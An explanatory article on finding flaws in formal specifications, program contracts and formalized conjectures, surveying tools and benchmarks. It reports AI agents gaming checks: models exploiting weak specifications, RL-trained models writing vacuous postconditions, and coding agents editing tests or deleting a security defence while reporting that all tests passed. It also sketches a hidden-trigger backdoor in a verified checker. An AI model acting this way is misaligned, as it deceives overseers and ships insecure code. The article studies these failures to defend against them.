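# AI agents as attackers of formal specifications and formal models

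## What it means to attack a formal specification

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a mathematical language precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers write specifications for software in which a rare bug can do serious damage, such as cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating-system kernels, and then prove that the code meets them. Mathematicians write theorems in the same kind of language so that a computer can check the proofs. In both cases, people sometimes get the statement wrong, and a valid proof of it then doesn't establish what they meant to prove.

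Attacking a specification means deliberately looking for such mistakes. The attacker, a person or an AI agent, usually tries to produce something that satisfies the specification exactly but that nobody wanted, such as a sorting program that throws the data away, or a disproof of a conjecture that works only because someone forgot to exclude zero. AI agents now write specifications, code and proofs faster than people can read them, so it matters whether agents can also find the flaws.

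### Specifications, programs and proofs

The author of a specification is the person or AI system that writes it. The intent is what the people who asked for the specification wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) defines a specification as a representation of the intent in a formal language. For a single function, the specification fixes the types of the input and output and adds a precondition that the input must meet and a postcondition that the output must meet.

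The implementation is the code that runs. One specification can have many implementations because it does not prescribe the algorithm. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives the example of a function that must sort the entries at every third position of a list and leave the others in place. Three short conditions specify this behavior, and none mentions a sorting method.

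A proof shows, by steps that a machine can check, that the implementation meets the specification on every permitted input. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, contrasts this with testing, which covers finitely many inputs and can miss a fault on the next one. Several kinds of software do the checking:

- In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI model writes the proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects it.
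- A program verifier such as Dafny or Verus takes code with its specification attached and hands most of the reasoning to an automatic solver.
- A model checker such as SPIN or NuSMV works on a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a system or its surroundings. It explores the states that the model can reach, and where a property fails it prints a trace, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

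An accepted proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that this is why a reader can believe a proof that a model wrote in an unsupervised run. The reader has to trust the checker and can ignore the model's reasoning. But the proof does not establish that the statement was the right one to prove.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a report on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, describes a defect that the proof did not catch. A routine in FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging cryptographic keys, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted every obligation it had for the routine, and the routine passed the test vectors for the smallest set. Only tests with known answers for the larger sets exposed the defect.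 The proof was correct, but it showed only that the routine had no run-time errors.

### Two sets of behaviours

Most of what can go wrong with a specification can be described by comparing two sets. A behaviour is a pair (x, y) of an input and the output that a program returns for it. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and I the set that the intent allows. A program P is also a set of behaviours. A proof that P meets the specification establishes P ⊆ S, but the users want P ⊆ I. S ⊆ I must hold for them to count on this for every program that has such a proof.

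A loophole is a result that the specification accepts but its users would not (a member of S outside I). A specification is weak if it has at least one loophole, and too strict if it rejects results the users would have accepted (members of I outside S). The same specification can be weak in one place and too strict in another.

A stricter precondition makes a specification more permissive. When an input fails the precondition, the program may return anything, so S contains every output for that input. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) illustrates its method with binary search, where the task is to find the smallest position of a value in a sorted array, or return -1 if the value is absent. One faulty specification has a precondition that requires strictly increasing entries. This excludes sorted arrays with repeated values, so a verified program may return anything on those arrays. Another faulty specification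 is too strict because its postcondition accepts only positions where the value occurs, and so rejects the correct answer -1 when the value is absent.

The literature has no settled terms for these faults. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* reverses these terms, calling a postcondition unsound when it accepts a wrong output and incomplete when it rejects a right one. Calling a specification "weak" if it accepts incorrect behaviour and "too strict" if it rejects correct behaviour avoids the conflict.

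A vacuous specification is the extreme case of a weak one. S contains every behaviour, so the specification rules nothing out. This happens when the postcondition is just "true", a flaw that Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for in machine-translated specifications. It also happens, less visibly, when no input can meet the precondition. A contradictory specification has requirements that no output can satisfy for some permitted input, so S is empty for that input and no program that returns an answer can pass. Its author usually notices, because every proof attempt fails. But if the contradiction is among the assumptions, every program passes, because anything follows from a contradiction.

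Misformalization is a mismatch between S and I when an informal statement, such as a textbook theorem or a published standard, determines I. For a theorem, which has no inputs and outputs, S is the set of cases that the formal statement admits, and I is the set that the mathematician had in mind. If the original tacitly meant positive numbers but the formal version also lets a variable be zero, the formal version admits one case too many. A prover can then refute the formal version at zero without answering the original question.

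Such mismatches are common in machine-made specifications. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that when models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automated check of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found further errors among the rest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from English into a formal planning language kept their meaning. That range is a poor guide to how the best current models perform, because it comes from one benchmark and the survey gives most of its principal claims its lowest certainty rating. Even so, a translation can satisfy every rule of the formal language and still mean the wrong thing.

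### The sorting example

Sorting is the standard classroom example because everyone knows what it means and most people specify it badly at first. Suppose the input is the list [3, 1, 3].

| The output must be | A program that passes | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| ordered | return the empty list | [] |
| ordered and as long as the input | return all zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| ordered, with the same values as the input | sort, but drop repeats | [1, 3] |
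| ordered and a rearrangement of the input | only a real sort | [1, 3, 3] |

If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be ordered, a program can satisfy it by returning the empty list, which has no two elements in the wrong order. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules this out but still allows a list of zeros. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives a similar example with an array, whose length cannot change. A loop satisfies the ordering condition by overwriting the array's contents with the numbers from 1 to n.

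The third row comes from *Case Study*, a tutorial for the verification language F\*. The tutorial starts from a deliberately weak specification that compares which values occur but not how often, so a program can satisfy it by keeping one copy of each value. Adding the length condition does not fix the specification, since [1, 1, 3] is ordered, has three entries and contains the same values as the input.

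Also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input closes all of these loopholes. For a list of numbers, exactly one output then passes, with the smallest number first, the next smallest second, and so on. *Week 9*, a Lean course page, states the two conditions in a few lines and gives a machine-checked proof that insertion sort, a simple sorting method, meets them.

Even so, S and I coincide only if the intent was just about numbers and their order. Someone who sorts customer records by surname may also want people with the same surname to stay in their original sequence, which requires a further condition. The definition also does not limit running time. Insertion sort satisfies it but is very slow on a list of a million entries. If a behaviour consists only of an input and an output, neither S nor I can account for speed or memory use unless someone expands what counts as a behaviour.

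Real specifications fail in much the same way. One task in the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues asked for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The formal version required the result to be sorted and required that, for every x, x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model found that the empty list passes, returned it, and proved that it met the specification. Both sides of the "exactly when" refer to the result, so for a value that the program has dropped, both sides are false and the condition holds. Any sorted selection of the input values without repeats would also have passed. The file contained test cases that expected the right answer, but only as comments.

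The model was searching for code that the checker would accept, and using the loophole was the shortest way to produce it, though nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications behind them were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

Expert readers miss these faults too. Lahiri describes a specification, which reviewers had labelled "strong", for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both inputs and the result to have no repeats. It did not require every common element to appear in the result, so the empty list again passes. The same automated evaluation also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, which copy-and-paste errors had introduced and human labelling had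 missed.

### Checking a witness and judging it

A witness is a concrete program, input, proof or trace that demonstrates a flaw. To show that a specification is weak, a witness has to lie in S and outside I. A machine can confirm that the witness satisfies S, which is a formal object, but it can't confirm in the same way that the witness violates I. Nobody has a formal version of I, since anyone who had one would have used it as the specification.

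The difficulty arises even in tiny requests. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. The second user would see a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4] as exploiting a loophole, even though it does what the first user wanted.

Lahiri treats this as a research problem called intent formalization, the automatic translation of informal requirements into specifications that a machine can check. These range from a handful of tests to full logical contracts. He identifies validating specifications as the bottleneck, because there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Most methods for getting round this rely on a judgement that someone made earlier. One method takes a test with a known correct output, changes the output so that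 it is wrong, and checks whether the specification rejects it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* does this by proof, and a specification fails if a model can prove that the wrong output satisfies it. Even with a proof, the result depends on whoever decided what the right output was, and it covers only the mistakes that someone thought to introduce.

Another approach is to show the user witnesses. TiCoder, a tool by Lahiri and colleagues, generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people who cannot write down what they want can often recognise a violation when they see one. An attacker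 relies on this ability when it gives the user a witness.

AI models can also judge specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked repairs to real software, uses a panel of language models to audit its specifications and treats their verdicts as evidence, not proof. Even a useful panel can be wrong as a whole, since models with similar training may overlook the same flaws.

Mechanical checks fall short most clearly when a loophole in the specification would allow a backdoor. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for solver output, so that nobody has to trust the solvers. One checker reads a solver's argument that a logical formula has no solution. Its specification requires that whenever the checker accepts, the formula really has none. A checker that rejects valid arguments whenever a hidden trigger appears would still meet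 this specification, which restricts only when the checker may accept. So would a checker that copies its input to an extra output channel. The developers worked out these attacks on paper without building them, and concluded that such a backdoor would pass every automatic check in their process. A stronger theorem, one that also requires the checker to accept every valid argument, would rule out the hidden trigger, but someone has to notice that this theorem is missing.

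*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a formal statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so reviewing them takes much less reading than reviewing the proof as well.

### Three targets

The attacks discussed so far target only the specification, but a verified system also depends on its formal model and the code that runs. M is the set of behaviours of the model that the proof is about, and R is the set of behaviours of the running code. Users are safe if R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ I. The proof covers only M ⊆ S, but an attacker can target any of the three inclusions.

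An attacker who targets the specification or model looks for a loophole in the specification S, or for something the formal model of the surroundings leaves out, such as a move available to an intruder on a network. The model belongs with the specification because the same author chose both, and the theorem holds only under the model's assumptions. Such an attack needs a judge to decide whether the loophole or omission goes against what the author intended.

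The verification boundary separates code that formal proofs cover from code that people trust without them. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of tools for zero-knowledge proofs, notes that developers who write the model separately from the code usually rely on testing to show that the two match. An attacker then looks for an input on which the model and the running program differ. Comparing their outputs confirms the difference, with little argument about intent.

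An attacker can target the proof checker. A bug in its kernel may let it accept a proof of False, a contradiction from which any statement can then be proved. Attackers have found such bugs in Lean. No judge has to decide whether such a proof exposes a flaw, because nobody intends a proof assistant to accept a contradiction.

The best-known evidence on where verified systems break predates AI agents. In *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found sixteen bugs connected with three verified distributed systems. By far the largest group was in the code between the verified part and everything else, typically a few hundred lines. Two were in the specifications. According to MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a specification "may promise too little or too much".

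Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objected that summaries of the work omitted that the researchers had searched the verified protocols themselves for more than eight months and found no bugs. The bugs they did find were in the parts that the proofs assumed were correct.

### Proposals to make AI safe by proof

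Some researchers want to rely much more on such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, and that its developers should supply a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a certificate, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

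The paper describes all three components as difficult to build. For the verifier, the difficulty is finding a proof for a large system, since a few hundred lines of code can check a finished proof, even one no human could follow. The other two components are S and M, at a scale where both are much harder to get right. According to the paper, the world model must cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much, which amounts to requiring R ⊆ M. The paper describes weaker and stronger ways to check the model. A weaker one is to test whether a machine-learned model gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. A stronger one is to have human experts audit the whole model, and a still stronger one is to prove that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The paper also calls for monitoring after deployment,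 so that a trustworthy backup can take over when observations contradict the model.

They show how error in the world model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the guaranteed probability is about 37%. The proof that the system is safe inside the model does not provide ε, so someone has to supply it separately.

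Their main concern about the safety specification is optimisation. An easily measured stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system searches for the best way to satisfy the stand-in. A rare loophole is therefore dangerous when something is searching S, even if it is tolerable when programs land in S more or less by accident. The empty list in the sorting benchmark is a harmless example. They conclude that a specification for a strong optimiser may have to be very accurate, and suggest that AI systems could help by criticising proposed specifications or by generating cases where two candidates differ. They give this suggestion only a few sentences and no experimental support.

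The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs such a programme, called Safeguarded AI. Ammann reports two changes of course in the second version of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). Because AI had progressed faster than it expected, ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for modelling and verification. An international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper had also become less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as the first application.

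The new thesis warns that once proofs are easy to produce, the risk moves to the specifications, because trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". It calls for tools that help people audit both by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, which is much the same work an attacker does. It also calls for run-time checks that incoming observations still fit the model, and for ways to convince an outsider that a proof applies to the system in front of them. ARIA wants all of these built before the programme ends in late 2027, but the thesis includes no measurements of how well AI agents do any of this work.

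Unlike a specification for a sorting function, one for an energy grid or a clinical trial sets how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over that choice, and she lists methods for combining their preferences among the open problems. Until those people agree, two competent judges can disagree about whether the same witness is a loophole.

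## Program contracts: wrong programs that the verifier accepts

A program contract specifies a single function by its precondition and postcondition. A machine can determine whether the contract allows two different outputs for the same input. If it does, a program that behaves differently from the original can also pass the verifier. A person can then inspect this witness and decide whether it is acceptable, since a machine can't judge it against the intent.

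*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates this search on contracts written in the language Dafny. Given a function that Dafny has already verified, the tool looks for either a proof that the contract allows only one output per input or a second program that also verifies but returns a different output. The search uses no AI model, but an AI agent took over most of the cases where the search gave up.

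### Searching for a second program

Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition. For an input x that meets P, the contract allows every output y for which Q(x, y) holds. Silva and colleagues call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for every input that meets P, and weak if it allows more than one for some such input. These definitions don't consider intent, so all the outputs that a weak contract allows may be acceptable.

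DafnyCert first tries to prove that the contract is strong. It writes a harness, a short piece of code that calls the function twice on equal inputs and claims that the two results are equal. When Dafny verifies code that calls a function, it ignores the function's body and reasons only from the contract. It can therefore prove the claim only if, for every x that meets P and all outputs y₁ and y₂,

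Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) together imply y₁ = y₂.

Such a proof shows that the contract allows at most one output. The contract also allows at least one, because Dafny has verified that the original function's output meets it.

A failed proof settles nothing, since Dafny sometimes misses proofs that exist. DafnyCert then looks for a second program:

1. It generates about 200 inputs that meet the precondition and records what the original function returns on each.
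2. It makes mutants, which are copies of the function with a deliberate change. One kind of change adds 1 to a number, another swaps the first two elements of a list, and another replaces the whole body with a default value.
3. It runs the verifier on each mutant with the contract unchanged, and throws away the mutants that fail.
4. It runs the surviving mutants on the recorded inputs until one of them returns something different from the original.

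The last step matters because a surviving mutant may compute exactly what the original computes, and then it is not evidence against the contract. The first step is hard when random inputs rarely satisfy the precondition. For example, a random list of numbers is almost never in increasing order. DafnyCert detects common preconditions of this kind and builds inputs that satisfy them, which raised the share of functions with at least one usable input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

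### A ladder with missing rungs

One function in the test set must return the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that a climber can get from the floor to the top. Its inputs are the heights of the existing rungs and the greatest distance the climber can cover in one step. The precondition requires at least one rung, positive heights in strictly increasing order, and a maximum step of at least 1. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0.

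The function comes from VeriEquivBench, Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of Dafny programs for LeetCode puzzles. The benchmark labels the function's contract strong. DafnyCert's harness fails at once, because two numbers that are both at least 0 need not be equal. The tool then tries a mutant that replaces the whole body with a single line setting the result to 0, and Dafny accepts it.

The tool picks an input with one rung at height 463 and a step of 1. The original program returns 462 and the mutant returns 0, which leaves the climber on the floor. The contract, the two programs and this input make up the certificate of weakness.

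### Why nobody has to trust the tool

Anyone can check either kind of certificate without trusting whoever or whatever produced it. For a certificate of weakness, they can have Dafny verify both programs again and then run the programs on the input. A certificate of strength consists of the function, the harness and any hints Dafny needed to complete the proof, and Dafny can check it again.

Someone could still cheat by altering the contract or by adding a statement that makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. Silva and colleagues therefore wrote a separate validator. It rebuilds the certificate's fixed text from the benchmark file and checks that the submitted certificate matches it byte for byte. The producer can fill in only certain marked regions, and the validator rejects any statement there that makes Dafny skip a proof.

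For certificates of strength, the validator also tests whether Dafny can prove a contradiction at the end of the harness. If it can, the assumptions contradict each other and the proof is worthless. This test can miss a contradiction, so a certificate of strength also depends on the assumption that some input meets the precondition. A user also has to trust the validator and Dafny, including the compiler used to run the programs.

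This arrangement made it safe to use an AI agent. DafnyCert failed to certify 340 of the 3,910 functions in the test set. Silva and colleagues solved four by hand and gave the other 336 to a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5, along with worked examples and access to the validator. The agent produced an acceptable certificate for every one, 279 of them on the first attempt, for about $90 in total. Of the 340 contracts, 268 were weak, and the agent supplied the second program and the input for nearly all of those. It thus found attacks that a mechanical search had missed, although the functions were short and the prompt described strategies that had worked before.

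### Results against the earlier checker

VeriEquivBench includes a checker, VEB-Check, which DafnyCert's proof of strength builds on. VEB-Check takes an arbitrary output, assumes that it meets the contract, calls the function once and has Dafny try to prove that the two outputs agree. The logic is the same as in DafnyCert's harness, but Dafny has less information about an arbitrary output than about one that a function has returned. For example, it has no guarantee that an array already existed in memory before the call. Some proofs fail for that reason alone, so a failed proof doesn't show that a contract is weak.

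| | VEB-Check | DafnyCert |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts proved strong, out of 587 | 453 | 515 |
| Contracts shown weak by a second program, out of 3,323 | 0 | 3,055 |
| Correlation with the final labels (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Computing time | 2.1 hours | 58.0 hours |

The final labels come from the completed set of certificates. VEB-Check's correlation is as high as 0.66 only because it counts every contract it can't prove strong as weak, and most contracts in the set are weak.

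The certificates contradict many of the benchmarks' own labels. Of the 359 single-function VeriEquivBench files labeled "strong", 252 (70.2%) have weak contracts. A language model had written one "strong" and one "weak" contract for each puzzle, so the label only indicates which of the two the model was trying to write. Human annotators did better, but in Dafny-Synthesis, a smaller benchmark, they still marked 19 of the 51 weak contracts as strong.

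An attacker doesn't need much intelligence to expose most of these weak contracts. In a sample with 431 of them, a mutant that ignores its input and returns a default value was enough to expose 68.7%. The test set consists of benchmark puzzles, many with machine-written contracts, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder for their method.

### When the freedom is harmless

The main objection to this method is that some contracts are meant to allow more than one output. If a function must return a position of a given value in a list, and the value occurs twice, either position is correct. A mutant that returns the last position instead of the first would produce a certificate of weakness, even though the contract has no loophole.

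Silva and colleagues answer that their labels describe the contract alone, while the benchmarks' labels describe how well the contract fits a task. The two kinds of label are connected when the task has a single right answer, because at least one of the two programs must then be wrong, and a contract that accepts both cannot fully capture the task. When several answers are right, the certificate shows only that the contract leaves a choice, and someone has to decide whether the author intended that.

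The answer is sound, but it does not show how many of the 3,323 weak contracts have real loopholes. Silva and colleagues do not count the tasks that have a single right answer. The share of such tasks is probably high, because most programming puzzles ask for a definite result. The crude mutant is also evidence of real loopholes, since few people would knowingly write a contract that one fixed output satisfies on every input.

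Behavior that a contract leaves open can look harmless but matter in a running system. IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny, removes duplicate requests, but its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Silva and colleagues recount that Fonseca's team disabled this removal with a small patch, and the system still verified. A duplicate request could then take effect twice, which does no damage when the request reads a file but does when it makes a payment.

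A strong contract can also be wrong. One contract in Dafny-Synthesis allows exactly one output for each input, but it is not the output the task describes. DafnyCert certifies this contract as strong, and only comparing it with the task description reveals the error.

### How common weak contracts are

DafnyCert's test set contains only programs that had already passed a verifier, and 85% of their contracts were weak. Other studies have used different methods to measure how meaningful it is for a program to pass.

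*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes three "surfaces" on which machine-written verified code can fail. On the first, the verifier rejects the program. On the second, the verifier accepts it, but the postcondition never refers to the separate specification it was supposed to enforce. On the third, the postcondition refers to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture the requirement.

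Their example of the third is a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a condition whose name, "MaxCorrect", sounds right, but the condition accepts any non-negative number. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore passes.

To measure the second surface, the researchers reran an earlier method for generating verified Python code with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined condition, and 94.7% had no postcondition. The model copied the form of the examples in the method's prompt, which had no postconditions either. The examples did include expected results for particular inputs, but Dafny assumes such statements are true during verification and tests them only when the program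 runs.

The 1.9% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. A postcondition can be good without naming a separate condition, and one that names a condition can still be empty, so Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating a missing reference as proof that a contract is vacuous. The 94.7% is harder to dismiss, because a contract without a postcondition doesn't constrain the function's result.

For the third surface, they used their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition lacks the reference. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Bad specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests could each account for some of these failures, and the study does not separate them.

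Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, found a similar pattern in Java. They collected 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. They then scored preconditions and postconditions separately on whether each accepts correct behaviour and rejects incorrect behaviour. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

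One of their examples is a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's postcondition requires a lowercase letter to become an uppercase letter but doesn't specify which one, and it doesn't constrain the output for any other character. A program that always returns "Q" would therefore pass. The precondition is too strict, because it excludes characters such as "+" that the function handles correctly. The specification's author has to tighten the postcondition and loosen the precondition, which a single overall score doesn't show.

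Weak contracts also distort measurements of how well models write verified code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected some solutions by hand and found that the models had written trivial ones where a weak Dafny contract allowed it. They also found that about a quarter of the specifications were faulty, but this is only a rough estimate because they inspected just five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. They reported one group of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its specifications were so weak. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of that group, compared with 17.9% of the other Lean tasks, and trivial solutions may explain part of the difference.

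Training can make the problem worse. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach small language models to write contracts for existing Dafny code. At first they rewarded a model whenever its output compiled and the verifier accepted it. The smallest model's acceptance rate rose from 33.6% to 92.8%, but the share of its contracts that were at least as strong as a reference contract rose only from 18.0% to 20.7%. The models had learned to leave out anything difficult to prove. Some outputs contained postconditions such as "11 > 10", which are true whatever the program does.

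Yan and colleagues then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as the reference. To earn it, a contract must accept every input the reference accepts, and on those inputs its postcondition must imply the reference's. With this reward, the largest model's share of contracts at least as strong as the reference rose from 37.3% to 55.3%, while its acceptance rate fell from 92.6% to 85.9%.

They also examined 115 failures of a mid-sized model trained with the extra reward, and classed 60 as weak, 51 as impossible for Dafny to verify, and 4 as trivial. The count of 60 may be too high because it includes cases where the comparison code did not parse. An automatic check can catch a postcondition that is just "true", but the weak ones look like real contracts, and somebody has to work out what they leave out.

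### Agents that report the flaws

In most of these studies, the researchers looked for the flaws, and the models produced or exploited them. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) instead had agents report flaws in human-written specifications. They used CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with a description and a reference specification. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

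In the first task, an agent read the description and wrote its own specification without seeing the reference. It then received the reference and had to prove the two equivalent. If it concluded that no proof was possible, it had to say whether one specification was wrong or both were defensible readings of the description, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample.

The audit found 80 of the 161 reference specifications faulty. An earlier check, which ran the specifications on generated inputs, had flagged 18. The final list comes from Claude's runs, which Sosso and colleagues inspected, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted every entry. The list marks 81 entries as faulty because one has a faulty helper definition instead of a faulty specification. The other two models largely agreed with Claude, and between them they attributed the fault to the benchmark in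 77 of the 81.

Most of the faults came from mistakes in writing Lean, not from misunderstanding the problem. Of the 80 specifications, 48 contained a recurring encoding mistake, such as leaving out brackets and so changing how Lean groups a formula. The most common mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification may be meant to require that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. Written with "and", it requires both that the list is not empty and that the result is its largest element, so no result can satisfy it when the list is empty.

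The agents were much better at finding faults when they compared specifications than when they wrote programs. Asked to write a program and prove that it met the reference specification, they exposed only about half of the faulty references. They completed the proof for many of the others, and Claude did so for 34 faulty specifications. A specification that is too weak doesn't block a proof, so an agent that is only trying to satisfy it has no reason to notice the fault. An agent that first writes its own specification from the description has something to compare the reference with.

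For 13 problems, Claude's specification differed from the reference, but both were reasonable readings of the description. To address this, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every admissible reading. Claude produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 matched a reference. GPT-5.4 also reported a fault in the reference for 8 problems where the final list records none, and 5 of these were among the 13 with two reasonable readings.

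The equivalence proof can also succeed merely because no program can meet either specification. CLEVER's theorem is true whenever exactly the same programs meet each specification on all inputs, so two such specifications count as equivalent even if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

### Specifications that nobody can meet

Authors working in Dafny or Lean usually discover a contradictory specification when a proof fails, but coding agents mostly lack that protection. They receive an English task description and a set of tests, and nobody checks beforehand that one program can satisfy both. The tests act as part of the specification, and the agent can often edit them.

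Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench in 2025 to see what agents do when the tests for a coding task contradict its description. They took ordinary coding tasks and changed the tests to create this conflict. A program that follows the description fails these tests, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, and the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. An agent might edit the tests, hard-code the expected outputs, or do what the tests require instead of what the user asked for. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that agents commonly cheat instead of pointing out the conflict, and gives a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software.

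The cheating can do damage. In one of their examples, the agent was told to preserve a defence against attackers who trick users into logging in under a session identifier the attackers already know. The defence gives the user a new identifier, which conflicted with the altered test. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed. Anyone who can slip a bad test into a project could exploit this.

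SpecGuard tries to prove that the description and the tests conflict before a coding agent starts work. One agent reads the description and the code, without seeing the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. Because the code may also be wrong, this agent is told to trust the description over the code. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. A third writes the code that connects the tests to the specification, so that Lean can check whether the specification gives a different answer from the one a test requires. If it does, no program can satisfy both, and Lean's kernel accepts a proof of this.

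The proof covers only the Lean versions, so if an agent has misread the description or a test, the kernel will accept a conflict that the real task doesn't have. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 certificates by hand and judged 52 of them faithful to the task. In each run the same model filled all three roles, so one misunderstanding could affect several parts of the certificate.

The system was tested on SWE-bench tasks with altered tests. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most proofs, with certificates for 51.1% of the conflicts. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, 72.8%, when the count also included cases where running the specification showed a disagreement but there was no full proof.

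For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol read each task and voted five times on whether it contained a conflict. This judge wrongly cleared 39.8% of the altered tasks, while SpecGuard with the same model cleared 8.1%. Most of that difference arises because SpecGuard can decline to answer, as it did on 34.9% of the altered tasks. The figures imply that SpecGuard detected about 57% of the conflicts and the judge about 60%. The judge also raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3% compared with 6.0%). SpecGuard's advantage is that it rarely clears a task that contains a conflict and usually supplies evidence that someone else can check.

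Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from recent GitHub projects, without selecting for ones that were easy to formalize. SpecGuard reported nine of them and produced a Lean certificate for eight.

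## Mathematical conjectures: proofs that solve the wrong statement

Sosso and colleagues asked their agents to look for faults, but an AI prover can expose faults in formalized mathematics without being asked, much as a model did when it returned the empty list for the sorting task. Given the formal statement of an open problem, the prover searches for a proof of the statement or its negation, and the easiest proof often works only because the formalizer forgot a condition. The result can be a three-line proof that appears to settle a problem open for decades, and somebody has to check whether the prover solved that problem or a different one.

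*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. AI systems exposed errors in the formal versions of two problems: a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480. Aristotle, a prover built by Harmonic, found a trivial proof of Problem 124, which revealed that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended.

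*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the last case differently. The formal statement of Problem 124 contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread a statement, but it doesn't establish that the statement is wrong.

### A repository that provers keep testing

*Formal Conjectures* describes an open repository of the same name, which Google DeepMind maintains. The repository holds 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved research problems and the rest are supporting statements. Other groups use these statements as reference versions. When OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, its Lean proof used the repository's existing statement with only technical changes. An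 error in that statement would have carried over into the result.

The maintainers look for errors in a loop:

1. A contributor submits a statement, usually written with AI tools. A person who knows both Lean and the mathematics reviews it, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, runs on it before it enters the repository.
2. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the whole repository.
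3. The maintainers inspect the results by hand. Most of them turn out to expose misformalizations.
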